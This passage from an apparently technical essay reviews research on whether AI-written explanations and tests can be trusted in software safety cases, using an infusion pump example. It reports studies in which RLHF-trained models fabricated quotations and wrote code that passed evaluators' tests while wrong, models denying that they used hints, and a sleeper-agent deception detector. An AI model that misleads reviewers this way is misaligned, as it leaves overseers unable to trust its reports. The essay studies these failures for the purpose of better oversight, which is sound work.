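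The review formula from the theoretical argument shows that a model repeating its answer may be only weak evidence that the answer is right. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20% of justifications are wrong and that a model, when challenged, defends 95% of its correct justifications and 90% of its wrong ones. Then 19.1% of the defended justifications are still wrong. Challenging the model is useful mainly when it changes its account, because two contradictory accounts can't both be true.

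Asking a model directly whether something influenced its answer has the same weakness. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that denied seeing any hint in a question while demonstrably using one. Asking for a testable prediction, as described earlier, is safer because the reviewer can check it without trusting the model.

### Faithful explanations and sound ones

An explanation is sound if its statements are true and its conclusion follows from them, whether or not it is faithful. Carrying the 1 correctly shows that 36 and 59 sum to 95, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku did not add them that way. Similarly, when people guess a theorem by intuition and prove it later, readers of the proof don't need to know how they guessed it.

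Conversely, a faithful explanation can be unsound. If the model wrote only two tests for the pump because it treated full branch coverage as verification of the hourly limit, the sentence in the safety case would accurately report the model's reason, but the conclusion still wouldn't follow.

For most justifications of code, the reviewer needs to know whether the argument is sound. The reviewer can inspect the program and its tests, which behave the same way whatever led the model to write them. Faithfulness matters mainly when the reviewer can't check soundness directly. If a model reports that it searched systematically for the pump's hazards and found twelve, the reviewer can't tell from the list alone whether there is a thirteenth. Confidence in the list depends partly on whether the model really searched, and it could have copied the hazards from another pump's file and described a search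 afterwards. Even here, a log of the files the model opened would be better evidence than its own account.

Faithfulness also matters when a model is part of the product. If a model chose each of the pump's doses, there would be no readable rule for a reviewer to inspect, and the safety case might use the model's explanations to predict its behaviour with the next patient. It would then need evidence that the explanations were faithful, which is hard to obtain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that no one can directly observe the correct answers needed to score a faithfulness test. It also found that training a model to do better on one such test did not consistently improve its results on others.

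## Experiments in which people judge convincing wrong answers

A reviewer who can inspect the code and the tests still has to notice when a justification doesn't follow from them. The theoretical argument predicted that training on approval would make this harder. The most direct test is to show people a model's answers from before and after such training and count how many wrong ones they accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this with 35 readers and 10 programmers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). Their results appear to strongly support the prediction, but a later re-examination found serious faults in how they had trained the models.

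### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards, each of which gives a score to a model's output.

- *True correctness* is what the developer actually wants, such as a program that works. Establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training.
- *Human rating* is the verdict of an individual person with limited time, who may take shortcuts and miss subtle errors.
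- *The training proxy* is an automatic score that stands in for human ratings, because training needs far more scores than people can supply.

A model that exploits only the proxy does little harm, because people can see that its output is bad. For example, researchers trained one earlier model to score well on an automatic measure of summary quality, and it produced summaries that people could barely read. The harm would be greater if human ratings rose with the proxy while true correctness did not change. Training does not use the human ratings, so this happens only if what the model learns from the proxy also convinces people.

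The first task was reading comprehension. The model answered a question about a story of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two proxies. One imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments on this kind of task. The other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers.

In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem. Because there were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, Wen and colleagues designed the proxy after watching how their evaluators worked. The evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the proxy rewarded a program for passing its problem's two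 simplest tests, defined as the two that the most programs from the initial model could pass. The proxy's correlation with the evaluators' ratings was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and the ratings (0.49).

The readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The programmers were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. Everyone earned more for correct decisions, and nobody knew which version of the model had produced an output. Wen and colleagues had dismissed 10 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers after a practice round, for reasons such as agreeing blindly with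 the model or testing carelessly, so those who remained were probably better than the average recruit.

### What the evaluators accepted

Training made people approve the outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly any more correct.

| Task and training proxy | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific proxy | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
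| Reading, Chatbot Arena proxy | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The false acceptance rate rose by about 24 percentage points on reading and 18.3 on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't be due to the trained model failing on different problems. With the task-specific proxy, the readers ended up with an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

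The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the increase in errors. The error rate rose for more than 70% of the readers and for nine of the ten programmers, not just for a few gullible people. However, ten programmers is a small sample, and the result for that group was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

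Wen and colleagues also trained models for correctness, rewarding a program only if it passed every test. These models wrote correct programs more often, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than with the proxies. This suggests that the weak proxy, rather than reinforcement learning in general, was the main cause of the increase.

### How the wrong answers got through

On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but people found the trained version's inventions more convincing. One question asked what would happen if funds went to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions wrongly answered that publishers would gain money. The initial version gave a loose chain of reasoning, while the trained version supplied quotations with named researchers and economic benefits in the billions. Wen and colleagues describe these quotations as fabricated. One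 evaluator agreed with the trained version's answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

In other cases the trained model quoted real fragments of the story that seemed to support a wrong answer. These arguments are harder to catch because a reader who looks up the quotation will find it. The initial version sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. The trained version defended the same option throughout and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect.

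The programming model wrote only a program, with no justification. Evaluators were persuaded by the code itself and by its passing their tests. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The initial model's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that there were any, and evaluators spotted this by reading the code. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious flaw and passed all five tests the evaluators wrote for it.

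The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program tested it instead, and these programs were good at passing the evaluators' tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the initial model's program on the same problem, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators would probably have accepted the infusion pump's program too, because two or three simple tests might easily not include one that crosses the hour.

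Wen and colleagues tried a modified deception detector on the model they had trained, and it did little better than guessing. The original detector, built by other researchers, reads a model's internal activations. It was almost perfect at identifying flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model intentionally trained to write them when a trigger appears in its input. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that nobody intended.

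### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) originally wanted to build on this work, and later published a critique of it, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in the ICLR blog post track. When they ran the original training code for the reading task, the proxy reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time regardless of the question. This made them suspicious, so they went through the code.

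Chandna and colleagues found that the reward model scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. It never received the story, so it could not check whether a quotation was real. The model in training received only part of each story, because the code cut the text short. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, it judged that 86 to 88% of them did not. A model trained this way can seldom learn to answer correctly, but it can still learn to write convincing arguments, and the reward model had no means of penalising those that were wrong.

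They then reran one of the three settings, reading with the Chatbot Arena proxy, after making several changes:

1. Both the reward model and the model in training received the whole story.
2. Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, which can't take in such long inputs.
3. The model wrote its reasoning before its answer instead of after it, and the reward model received more detailed instructions.

Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

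To separate the effects, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but withheld the story from the reward model again and cut it short for the model in training. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so most of the improvement came from having the story. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, which fits poorly with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for it. The choice of model or the wording of the instructions must have mattered too, but they didn't test those two separately.

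They ran no human study. Even at 72% accuracy, more than a quarter of the answers were wrong, and nobody has measured whether people would catch those errors more or less easily than the initial model's. As in the earlier imitation example, a model can make fewer errors but ones that are harder to catch.

The critique includes only small checks of the programming task. Around a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the training setup, so the model sometimes had to solve a problem it had only partly seen. The setup also limited program length, which could have encouraged dense code and might explain some of the unreadability. The version of the critique posted in December 2025 says it would be somewhat surprising if these issues accounted for most of the programming result.

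### Wen's reply

Wen and colleagues replied in that same December version that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because the experiment was meant to simulate flawed supervision. They still consider the misleading behaviour unintended, because they had not prompted the model to deceive anyone, given it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that using a reward that a model can exploit doesn't by itself make the exploitation intentional, since every reward based on human preferences can be exploited.

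The researchers also defended their setup as realistic. Raters with limited time can't check a long document for every answer, and withholding the story from the reward model was meant to represent this. Popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may have no alternative. The researchers accepted that where unintended behaviour ends and induced behaviour begins is debatable.

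The reply is persuasive about intention but much less so about realism. A hurried rater sees some of the story and can look up a suspicious quotation, as Wen and colleagues' own evaluators could, whereas this reward model saw none of it. The comparison with hurried raters also doesn't explain why the model in training should be unable to read the text it is answering questions about. The original paper had presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions the missing story. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but a reader would have to look closely to realise what that implied.

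### What survives

Faults in the training code don't invalidate the evaluators' judgements of those outputs. The evaluators had the story, didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and accepted many more of the trained model's wrong answers. The experiment therefore shows that one set of wrong answers can be much more convincing than another set of wrong answers to the same questions.

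The experiment doesn't show that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. In the one setting that Chandna and colleagues reran, training made the model more accurate when both it and the reward model could read the story. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they consider the risk plausible for future models, but they argue that the experiment provides little evidence of how often or how strongly this happens in practice. The experiment also used small models from 2023, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

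The programming result has held up better, mostly because nobody has rerun the experiment. It fits the term RLHF least well, since the training used no human ratings and the reward came from two easy tests. That makes it more relevant to safety cases for software, where developers may well reward a coding model for passing tests. If those tests are too few and too simple, the model may learn to write programs that also pass the few simple tests a reviewer would think of. Training on the full set of tests largely avoided this problem.

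### Changing only the explanation

Wen and colleagues' experiment can't isolate the effect of the justification, because the programming model wrote no explanations and the reading model's arguments varied in quality. Other researchers have kept the answer fixed and varied the text around it.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct, going only by the explanation. The questions came from exams and trivia collections, and most participants could not have answered them unaided. With the models' default explanations, people overestimated how often the models were right. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were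 no more accurate. If raters in RLHF react the same way, they will reward explanations for being longer.

A model's output probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right, but its default explanations did not convey it. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to those probabilities, so that an explanation sounded uncertain when the model was uncertain, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

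Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources together in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The first two columns of figures below show how often people gave the same final answer as Theta. The last column, calculated from those two, shows the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

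| What came with the answer | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51.4% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49.0% |

People accepted more correct answers and more wrong answers when they were given an explanation. The increase was larger for correct answers, so the accepted answers were slightly better overall, as expected from the acceptance formula. The increase for wrong answers may have been smaller partly because people already accepted 78% of them without an explanation, which left little room for an increase. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, and the wrong answers were often the intuitive ones. For a safety case, the increase in accepted wrong answers is still the more worrying result,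 because one accepted error about an infusion pump can do more harm than several unnecessary queries.

Participants rated justifications for wrong answers about as highly as justifications for correct ones, with averages of 5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale. If reviewers judge like these participants, a justification that seems clear and well reasoned would be poor evidence that its conclusion is correct.

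Sources were the only addition that made people accept fewer wrong answers. These sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of everything that models cite. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. Most people who opened a source for a wrong answer still accepted that answer, but 37% ended up with the right one, compared with 24% of those who didn't open any. The people who opened sources may already have been more careful.

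In a software safety case, the equivalent of a source is a link to the test log or line of code that a justification describes. Participants in Kim and colleagues' main experiment clicked on sources 26% of the time, which suggests that providing the link isn't enough and that somebody has to make sure reviewers open it. Observing reviewers might help. In a separate study, 16 people who talked through their thinking during a session with the researchers clicked on sources 64% of the time, though the two setups differed in other ways.

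### Contradictions that readers can see

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent put the share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, and only 3 of the 12 questions had contradictory explanations, so something else about those three questions could have caused part of the difference.

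The result does agree with reports from Wen and colleagues' readers that the initial model's arguments sometimes switched sides. People treat contradictions as a warning sign, so if a model contradicts itself less often without making fewer errors, its errors are harder to notice. Contradictions are also a limited warning sign in justifications of code. The coverage sentence about the pump, for example, doesn't contradict itself but conflicts with the safety requirement, which is in another document.

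Asking for arguments against an answer as well as for it is one way to show readers the conflict. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared this with more familiar kinds of explanation. They showed high school graduates answers to problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and the other four also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

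The accuracy figures imply that people accepted about 53% of wrong answers with no explanation, 58% with an argument in favour, 55% with the full reasoning, 52% with the summary and 47% with arguments on both sides. Arguments on both sides did best, and acceptance of correct answers rose from 61% to 68% rather than falling, as it does with a general warning to be sceptical. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of 5 to 11 points could easily be due to chance.

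The paper's data are more favourable to ordinary explanations than its summary suggests. The summary says that reasoning traces and arguments in favour increased "false trust", defined as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that definition, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%, and lowest with arguments on both sides, at 40.9%. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised acceptance of correct answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. An argument in favour did raise the false acceptance rate, but only slightly.

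An argument against an answer works roughly like a defeater. For the pump, a useful one would be that no test has doses on both sides of the hour. A model that fails to detect this problem might instead produce a weak objection, such as that the tests use only whole numbers of milligrams, which could leave a reader more reassured than before.

### From students to safety assessors

None of these experiments included a trained safety assessor, so they can't provide a false acceptance rate for assessors. They can show which features of a wrong answer people miss, and some of the differences between the participants and an assessor suggest where the results are likely to apply to assessors.

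Time is the most obvious difference. Three minutes isn't long enough to read 5,000 tokens carefully. But groups of three to five people working without a time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions, and people without time limits also wrote the programming tests that exposed the faulty programs. People could therefore find the errors given enough time, and an assessor with days to spend should catch many that a student with ten minutes would miss. Such experiments need a known right answer, which comes from careful people, so they leave out any error that those people would also miss.

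Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who could follow an explanation but couldn't check the answer, and Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people can't answer from memory. An assessor who can check a claim directly has less reason to depend on the explanation, but few assessors can check every part of a safety case. A software engineer who could find the pump's faulty counter may not know whether ten minutes' warning gives a nurse enough time to reach the patient, and on that claim is in much the same position as a lay participant. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study show that some relevant skill isn't always enough either, though trials of professional code review are a better guide to what experienced engineers catch.

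The proportion of wrong answers was also unrealistic. Theta and the model in Palod and colleagues' study were both wrong half the time, because researchers need plenty of wrong answers to measure how people respond to them. In practice, most of the justifications an assessor reads may be sound. An assessor who has just approved fifty sound ones could well read the next less carefully, in which case these experiments would underestimate the problem.

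Finally, the participants mostly had to accept or reject an answer, whereas an assessor can send questions back to the developer. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment closer to this, which also measured how often a person's feedback led the model to correct a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question. When a wrong answer came with neither an explanation nor sources, 65% did, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. If assessors respond the same way, a fluent justification could keep them from asking the questions that would have exposed the error.

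## Experiments on tests and coverage that seem to support wrong code

Tests can also mislead an assessor who turns to them out of distrust for a model's explanation. Fluent prose doesn't affect whether tests pass, but a model that wrote them after reading the program may have copied the expected results from the program's behavior. The tests would then pass even where that behavior is wrong.

The infusion pump's two tests don't have this problem, because both oracles match the requirement. But suppose someone gives a model the source code and asks for more tests. The model reads that the running total resets on the hour, so it writes a test of the reset:

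```
10:59   request 9 mg   expect: deliver
11:01   request 9 mg   expect: deliver
```

This is a reasonable test of the code as written, and it passes. It also records 18 mg in two minutes as correct behaviour. Branch coverage is still 100%, the suite now has three tests instead of two, and someone writing a justification can truthfully mention doses on both sides of the hour. If an engineer later corrects the program, this test will fail, making the correction look like an error.

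The model chose two times for which the faulty program and a correct one behave differently, so only the expected result is wrong. Testing researchers say that a test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, and detects the fault if its oracle also flags the difference. The test above triggers the clock-hour fault but doesn't detect it.

Automatic test generators had this weakness before language models existed. EvoSuite, a well-known generator for Java, treats the program's current behaviour as correct and writes expected results to match it. The resulting tests are useful for regression testing, which checks whether later changes have altered existing behaviour, but they can't show that the original behaviour was right. Language models might do better, because they can also use names, comments and requirements to infer what the programmer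 intended.

### Tests written after reading faulty code

Two groups published evidence on this in autumn 2024. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, used code from 24 open-source Java repositories. They showed a model either the original code or a version with a small planted fault, along with a test whose final check had been removed and a proposed assertion, the line that states the expected result. The model had to say whether the assertion was correct. The table covers only correct assertions, so the right answer was always yes.

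| Model | Said yes, original code | Said yes, faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |

These figures come from prompts that included the whole surrounding class and its documentation. The models also did worse on faulty code than on correct code when given less context, and the drop across all the prompts was between 6 and 16 percentage points. Most of the models' judgments were unreliable even on correct code, and faults made them somewhat less reliable.

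When the researchers replaced descriptive names in developers' tests with labels such as "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. Descriptive names carry information about what the programmer meant, which can include the programmer's misunderstandings. The pump's variable name, "given_since_clock_hour_began", would lead a model towards the wrong test.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had 11 models write tests for short Python problems. They counted a test as right if a correct program passed it. When the models saw the task description and a correct program, 73.9% of their tests were right, compared with 47.1% when they saw the same description and an incorrect program. On 41 examples from real software, tests written from correct code detected 13.5% of the bugs, compared with 7.1% for tests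 written from faulty code. Only those 41 of almost a thousand examples were usable. For most of the others, the models wrote no correct tests from either version. Huang and colleagues concluded that model-written tests suit mature code, and that on new code they are more likely to "bake in" errors.

A developer whose program is faulty has no correct program to show the model, so the practical alternative is to show it no program at all. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much this would help. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten programs for each of a large set of Python tasks. From the programs that gave wrong answers, they dropped any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests and used the hardest remaining fault for each task. The models then wrote tests either in a fresh session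 with only the task description, or in a conversation that already contained the faulty program as the model's own earlier reply, as it would if a developer asked for code and then for tests.

Models that saw only the description wrote tests that detected 25% of the faults, while models that had seen the faulty program wrote tests that detected about 14%. Later papers sometimes shorten this to a fall from 25% to 14% caused by faulty code, which could wrongly suggest that the 25% came from models that saw correct code.

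| Model | Detection lost after seeing the faulty program | Line coverage, description only | Line coverage, after the faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.6 points | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.8 points | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.7 points | 98.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.6 points | 96.6% | 95.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 points | 95.7% | 96.0% |

Readers couldn't tell from coverage alone which test suites found more faults. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3, the suites that found fewer faults had slightly higher coverage. The number of tests was no better a guide. When the researchers had the models check their own tests with verification questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but these still detected fewer faults than the tests written from the description. Asking the models to reason step by step or to summarise the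 code first didn't help either.

The two Python studies disagree about whether a task description can offset faulty code. In the 2026 experiment, adding the description to the faulty program improved detection by only 1.9 points on average. In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-4's tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, detected 64.7% of the faults when the model was given only the faulty program. Adding the description raised this to 92.9%, close to the 95.3% it reached with the description alone. The choice of faults probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Huang and colleagues picked faulty programs at random, and many of those would visibly conflict with the description, whereas the later study picked the subtlest fault available. The pump's fault is also subtle, since the code and the requirement both appear to describe an hourly limit of 10 mg.

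### Generated tests in a project's history

A wrong test can stay in use after the session that produced it ends. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, followed such tests through the histories of three large Python projects, SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They took 145 pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review, and planted small faults in the changed code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model could detect when given both the correct and faulty versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty pull request without being given the correct version.

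The researchers ran every test on both versions and sorted the tests by the results.

| Kind of test | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

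By these definitions, the pump's two original tests are weak, and the test that expects a second 9 mg dose at 11:01 is fault-enforcing. One fault-enforcing test in SciPy was for a function with an optional setting. The planted fault reversed the check for whether the setting was missing, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The model wrote a test asserting that the call should raise an error.

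Most tools that generate regression tests keep a test only if it passes on the current code, and repair or discard the rest. When the code is faulty, this rule removes every fault-revealing test. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests to count them. If they had applied the usual rule, 21% of the accepted tests in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas would have been fault-enforcing (calculated from their counts), and none would have revealed a fault. Part of the problem therefore comes from the tool's rule rather than the model. The model's ability wasn't the main limit either, because a model had written a test that detected each of these faults when it could compare the two versions.

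Charoosaei and colleagues then applied each fault to the code as it stood after every later pull request and reran the fault-enforcing test. By the end of the recorded history, 83% to 91% of these tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Nearly all the others could no longer be used because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven of 2,480 began to detect their fault. The projects' own tests later caught the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. In a further simulation, which the researchers call a deliberately adverse stress test, they let faults from many pull requests accumulate in one codebase. Most of the generated tests still passed with up to 24 faults present.

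The persistence is not very surprising, because an unchanged test on unchanged code gives the same result and the simulation includes no user who reports a bug. The simulation still shows that ordinary development rarely removes these tests by accident. The planted faults were simple edits, and their frequency in the experiment does not measure how often real pull requests contain faults that tests miss. The 8% to 17% figure is the share of tests that enforce such a fault when the code already has one.

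### Mutation testing on the pump

Mutation testing is stricter than coverage because it also evaluates the oracles. Each small change to the program produces a "mutant", which the suite detects if a test that passed on the original fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants detected, usually excluding those that no test could detect because they behave exactly like the original.

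The pump's dose check adds the new dose to the amount already given and refuses if the sum exceeds 10 mg. Three possible mutants are:

- "exceeds 10" becomes "reaches or exceeds 10";
- 10 becomes 11;
- plus becomes minus.

The table shows what each version does in four tests. All doses fall within one clock hour. The first two rows are the original tests. Bold marks a result that differs from the expected one, which means the test detects the mutant.

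| Test | Expected | Present code | Reaches or exceeds | 11 for 10 | Minus for plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg after 2 mg | deliver | deliver | deliver | deliver | deliver |
| 8 mg after 5 mg | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | **deliver** |
| 5 mg after 5 mg | deliver | deliver | **refuse** | deliver | deliver |
| 6 mg after 5 mg | refuse | refuse | refuse | **deliver** | **deliver** |

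The original suite has full branch coverage but detects only the minus mutant, because 5 − 8 is far below 10. Its sums, 7 mg and 13 mg, are too far from the limit to reveal a small shift in it. Adding the last two tests raises the score from one in three mutants to all three. This is a real improvement, because the suite would now catch someone typing 11 instead of 10.

The clock-hour fault is still there. Each mutant alters existing code, and the program has no sum over the last 60 minutes to alter. Coverage has the same limit because it only measures which existing lines run.

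A more thorough tool might also delete the line that resets the total on the hour. To detect that mutant, a test needs doses in different clock hours. For example, a test could request 9 mg at 9:30 and 9 mg at 11:01, and pass if the pump delivers both. The doses are more than an hour apart, so the oracle is right. The present code passes and the mutant blocks the second dose, so the test detects the mutant but doesn't reveal the fault in the present code. The bad test from the start of this section, with doses at 10:59 and 11:01, would raise the score equally, because the tool only compares the mutant's result with the original program's and doesn't check whether the oracle is right.

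The surviving mutant could still lead someone to the fault. An engineer who wonders what the pump should do at 11:01, and looks it up in the requirement instead of running the program, will write the test that the original suite lacked, here with a third request added:

```
10:59   request 9 mg   expect: deliver
11:01   request 9 mg   expect: refuse
12:00   request 9 mg   expect: deliver
```

The current program fails at the second line. The third line is for the corrected program, which should allow another dose once the 10:59 dose is more than 60 minutes old.

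### How much coverage and mutation scores predict

Researchers have argued about coverage for decades. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier work on programs written by people. In small experiments in the 1990s, test suites that scored higher on these criteria tended to detect more real faults, and mutation testing did best. Many later studies planted faults in correct programs and counted how many the tests caught. In 2017, Chekam and colleagues objected that a tester usually starts with a program that may already be faulty, which changes what the measurements mean. They still found that suites with high mutation scores detected more faults. *Coverage is not strongly correlated with test suite effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) had taken a more sceptical view.

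Hamidi and colleagues asked whether the criteria work when models write both the program and the tests. Five models produced 233,300 programs for four sets of Python tasks, partly from descriptions that other researchers had deliberately made vague or incomplete. Of these, 73,785 were faulty. Most of the faults were easy to trigger, and half of the faulty programs failed at least a third of the tests. The team excluded the easy faults and kept the hardest one to trigger for each task and model, which left 6,066.

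For each fault, they drew tests at random from a pool of model-written tests, keeping a test only if it raised the chosen measure, and stopped when the selection scored as high as the whole pool. They did this 100 times for each measure.

| Suite selected for | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1–2% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 1–2% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1–2% |

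On average, mutation testing did better on one set of tasks and branch coverage did better on another, and most of the differences were small. These averages don't support the description of mutation testing in the paper's abstract as marginally better than coverage.

More importantly, the two columns show that the tests reached the faulty behaviour in about a third of the programs but almost never flagged it, because their oracles were wrong. Selecting more tests would not have helped much, since even the full pools detected only 3% to 8% of the faults. The faults were chosen to be difficult, and the vague task descriptions may have made some of them impossible to recognise without the reference solution, so these results do not estimate how often model-written tests miss ordinary bugs. They do show that a suite can score as well as its pool allows on all three measures and still miss nearly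 every fault in a hard set.

### What a safety case can say

A coverage figure supports only a narrow claim. For the pump, the claim is that "the tests executed both branches of the dose check", assuming that someone really ran them. That is worth including, though a low figure would be more informative because it would point to untested code. But coverage does not support a justification that adds "which verifies the hourly limit".

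| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 100% branch coverage | Both outcomes of the check occurred during testing | Whether the expected results are right |
| All three mutants detected | The tests would reveal these three changes to the check | Whether the check was right before the changes |
| A pass on the test taken from the requirement | The pump refuses the second of these two doses | Other sequences of doses |

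The percentages in a test report don't show where the expected results came from. A safety case therefore has to state separately who or what wrote the expected results, which document they were based on, and whether the writer had seen the program first. In the experiments above, coverage could not distinguish suites that detected 25% of the faults from suites that detected 14%, but this information did.

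Konstantinou and colleagues also point out that if a published evaluation has a model write code and then tests in one session, the tests may look better or worse than they would have if written independently. If a developer cites such an evaluation in a safety case as evidence that the testing tool works, that evidence may be skewed in the same way.

### The case for model-written tests

Model-written tests still compare well with those from older generators. In Konstantinou and colleagues' Java study, assertions written by models gave mutation scores up to 2.96% higher than EvoSuite's. The margin is small, but EvoSuite had been in development for much longer, and developers can read model-written tests more easily. When code already works, regression tests are supposed to copy its behaviour.

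Tests written from the specification alone find more existing faults than tests written with the faulty program also in view, even when the specification is not very good. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with task descriptions that other researchers had deliberately weakened, for instance by making the wording vague. Tests written from these descriptions still detected 10.6 to 14 percentage points more of the faults than tests written from the full description and the faulty program together.

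It may also be possible to repair existing tests. Hamidi and colleagues took inputs that triggered a fault, hid the program, and asked a model to supply the expected result, or oracle, from the task description. Fault detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average for suites selected by mutation score, and from 1% to 28.6% in the best case. It didn't change for suites selected by coverage. The researchers attribute this to the new oracles leaving the test inputs unchanged. That would explain why coverage stayed the same, but not why better oracles would detect no more faults, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

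Charoosaei and colleagues suggest an easier change, in which tools report a failing test as a possible fault in the code instead of discarding it. This would produce false alarms. In their data, between 6 and 8 tests failed on both versions for every one that revealed a fault, and somebody would have to check them all.

None of these improvements makes the tests reliable. Even when they were not shown the code, the models in the 2026 experiment missed three quarters of the hard faults. Most of them were small and inexpensive, and none of the 2026 studies tested the strongest models available that year. Stronger models might detect more conflicts between a program and its requirement. Charoosaei and colleagues suspect they might also follow the program more closely, but nobody has measured this.

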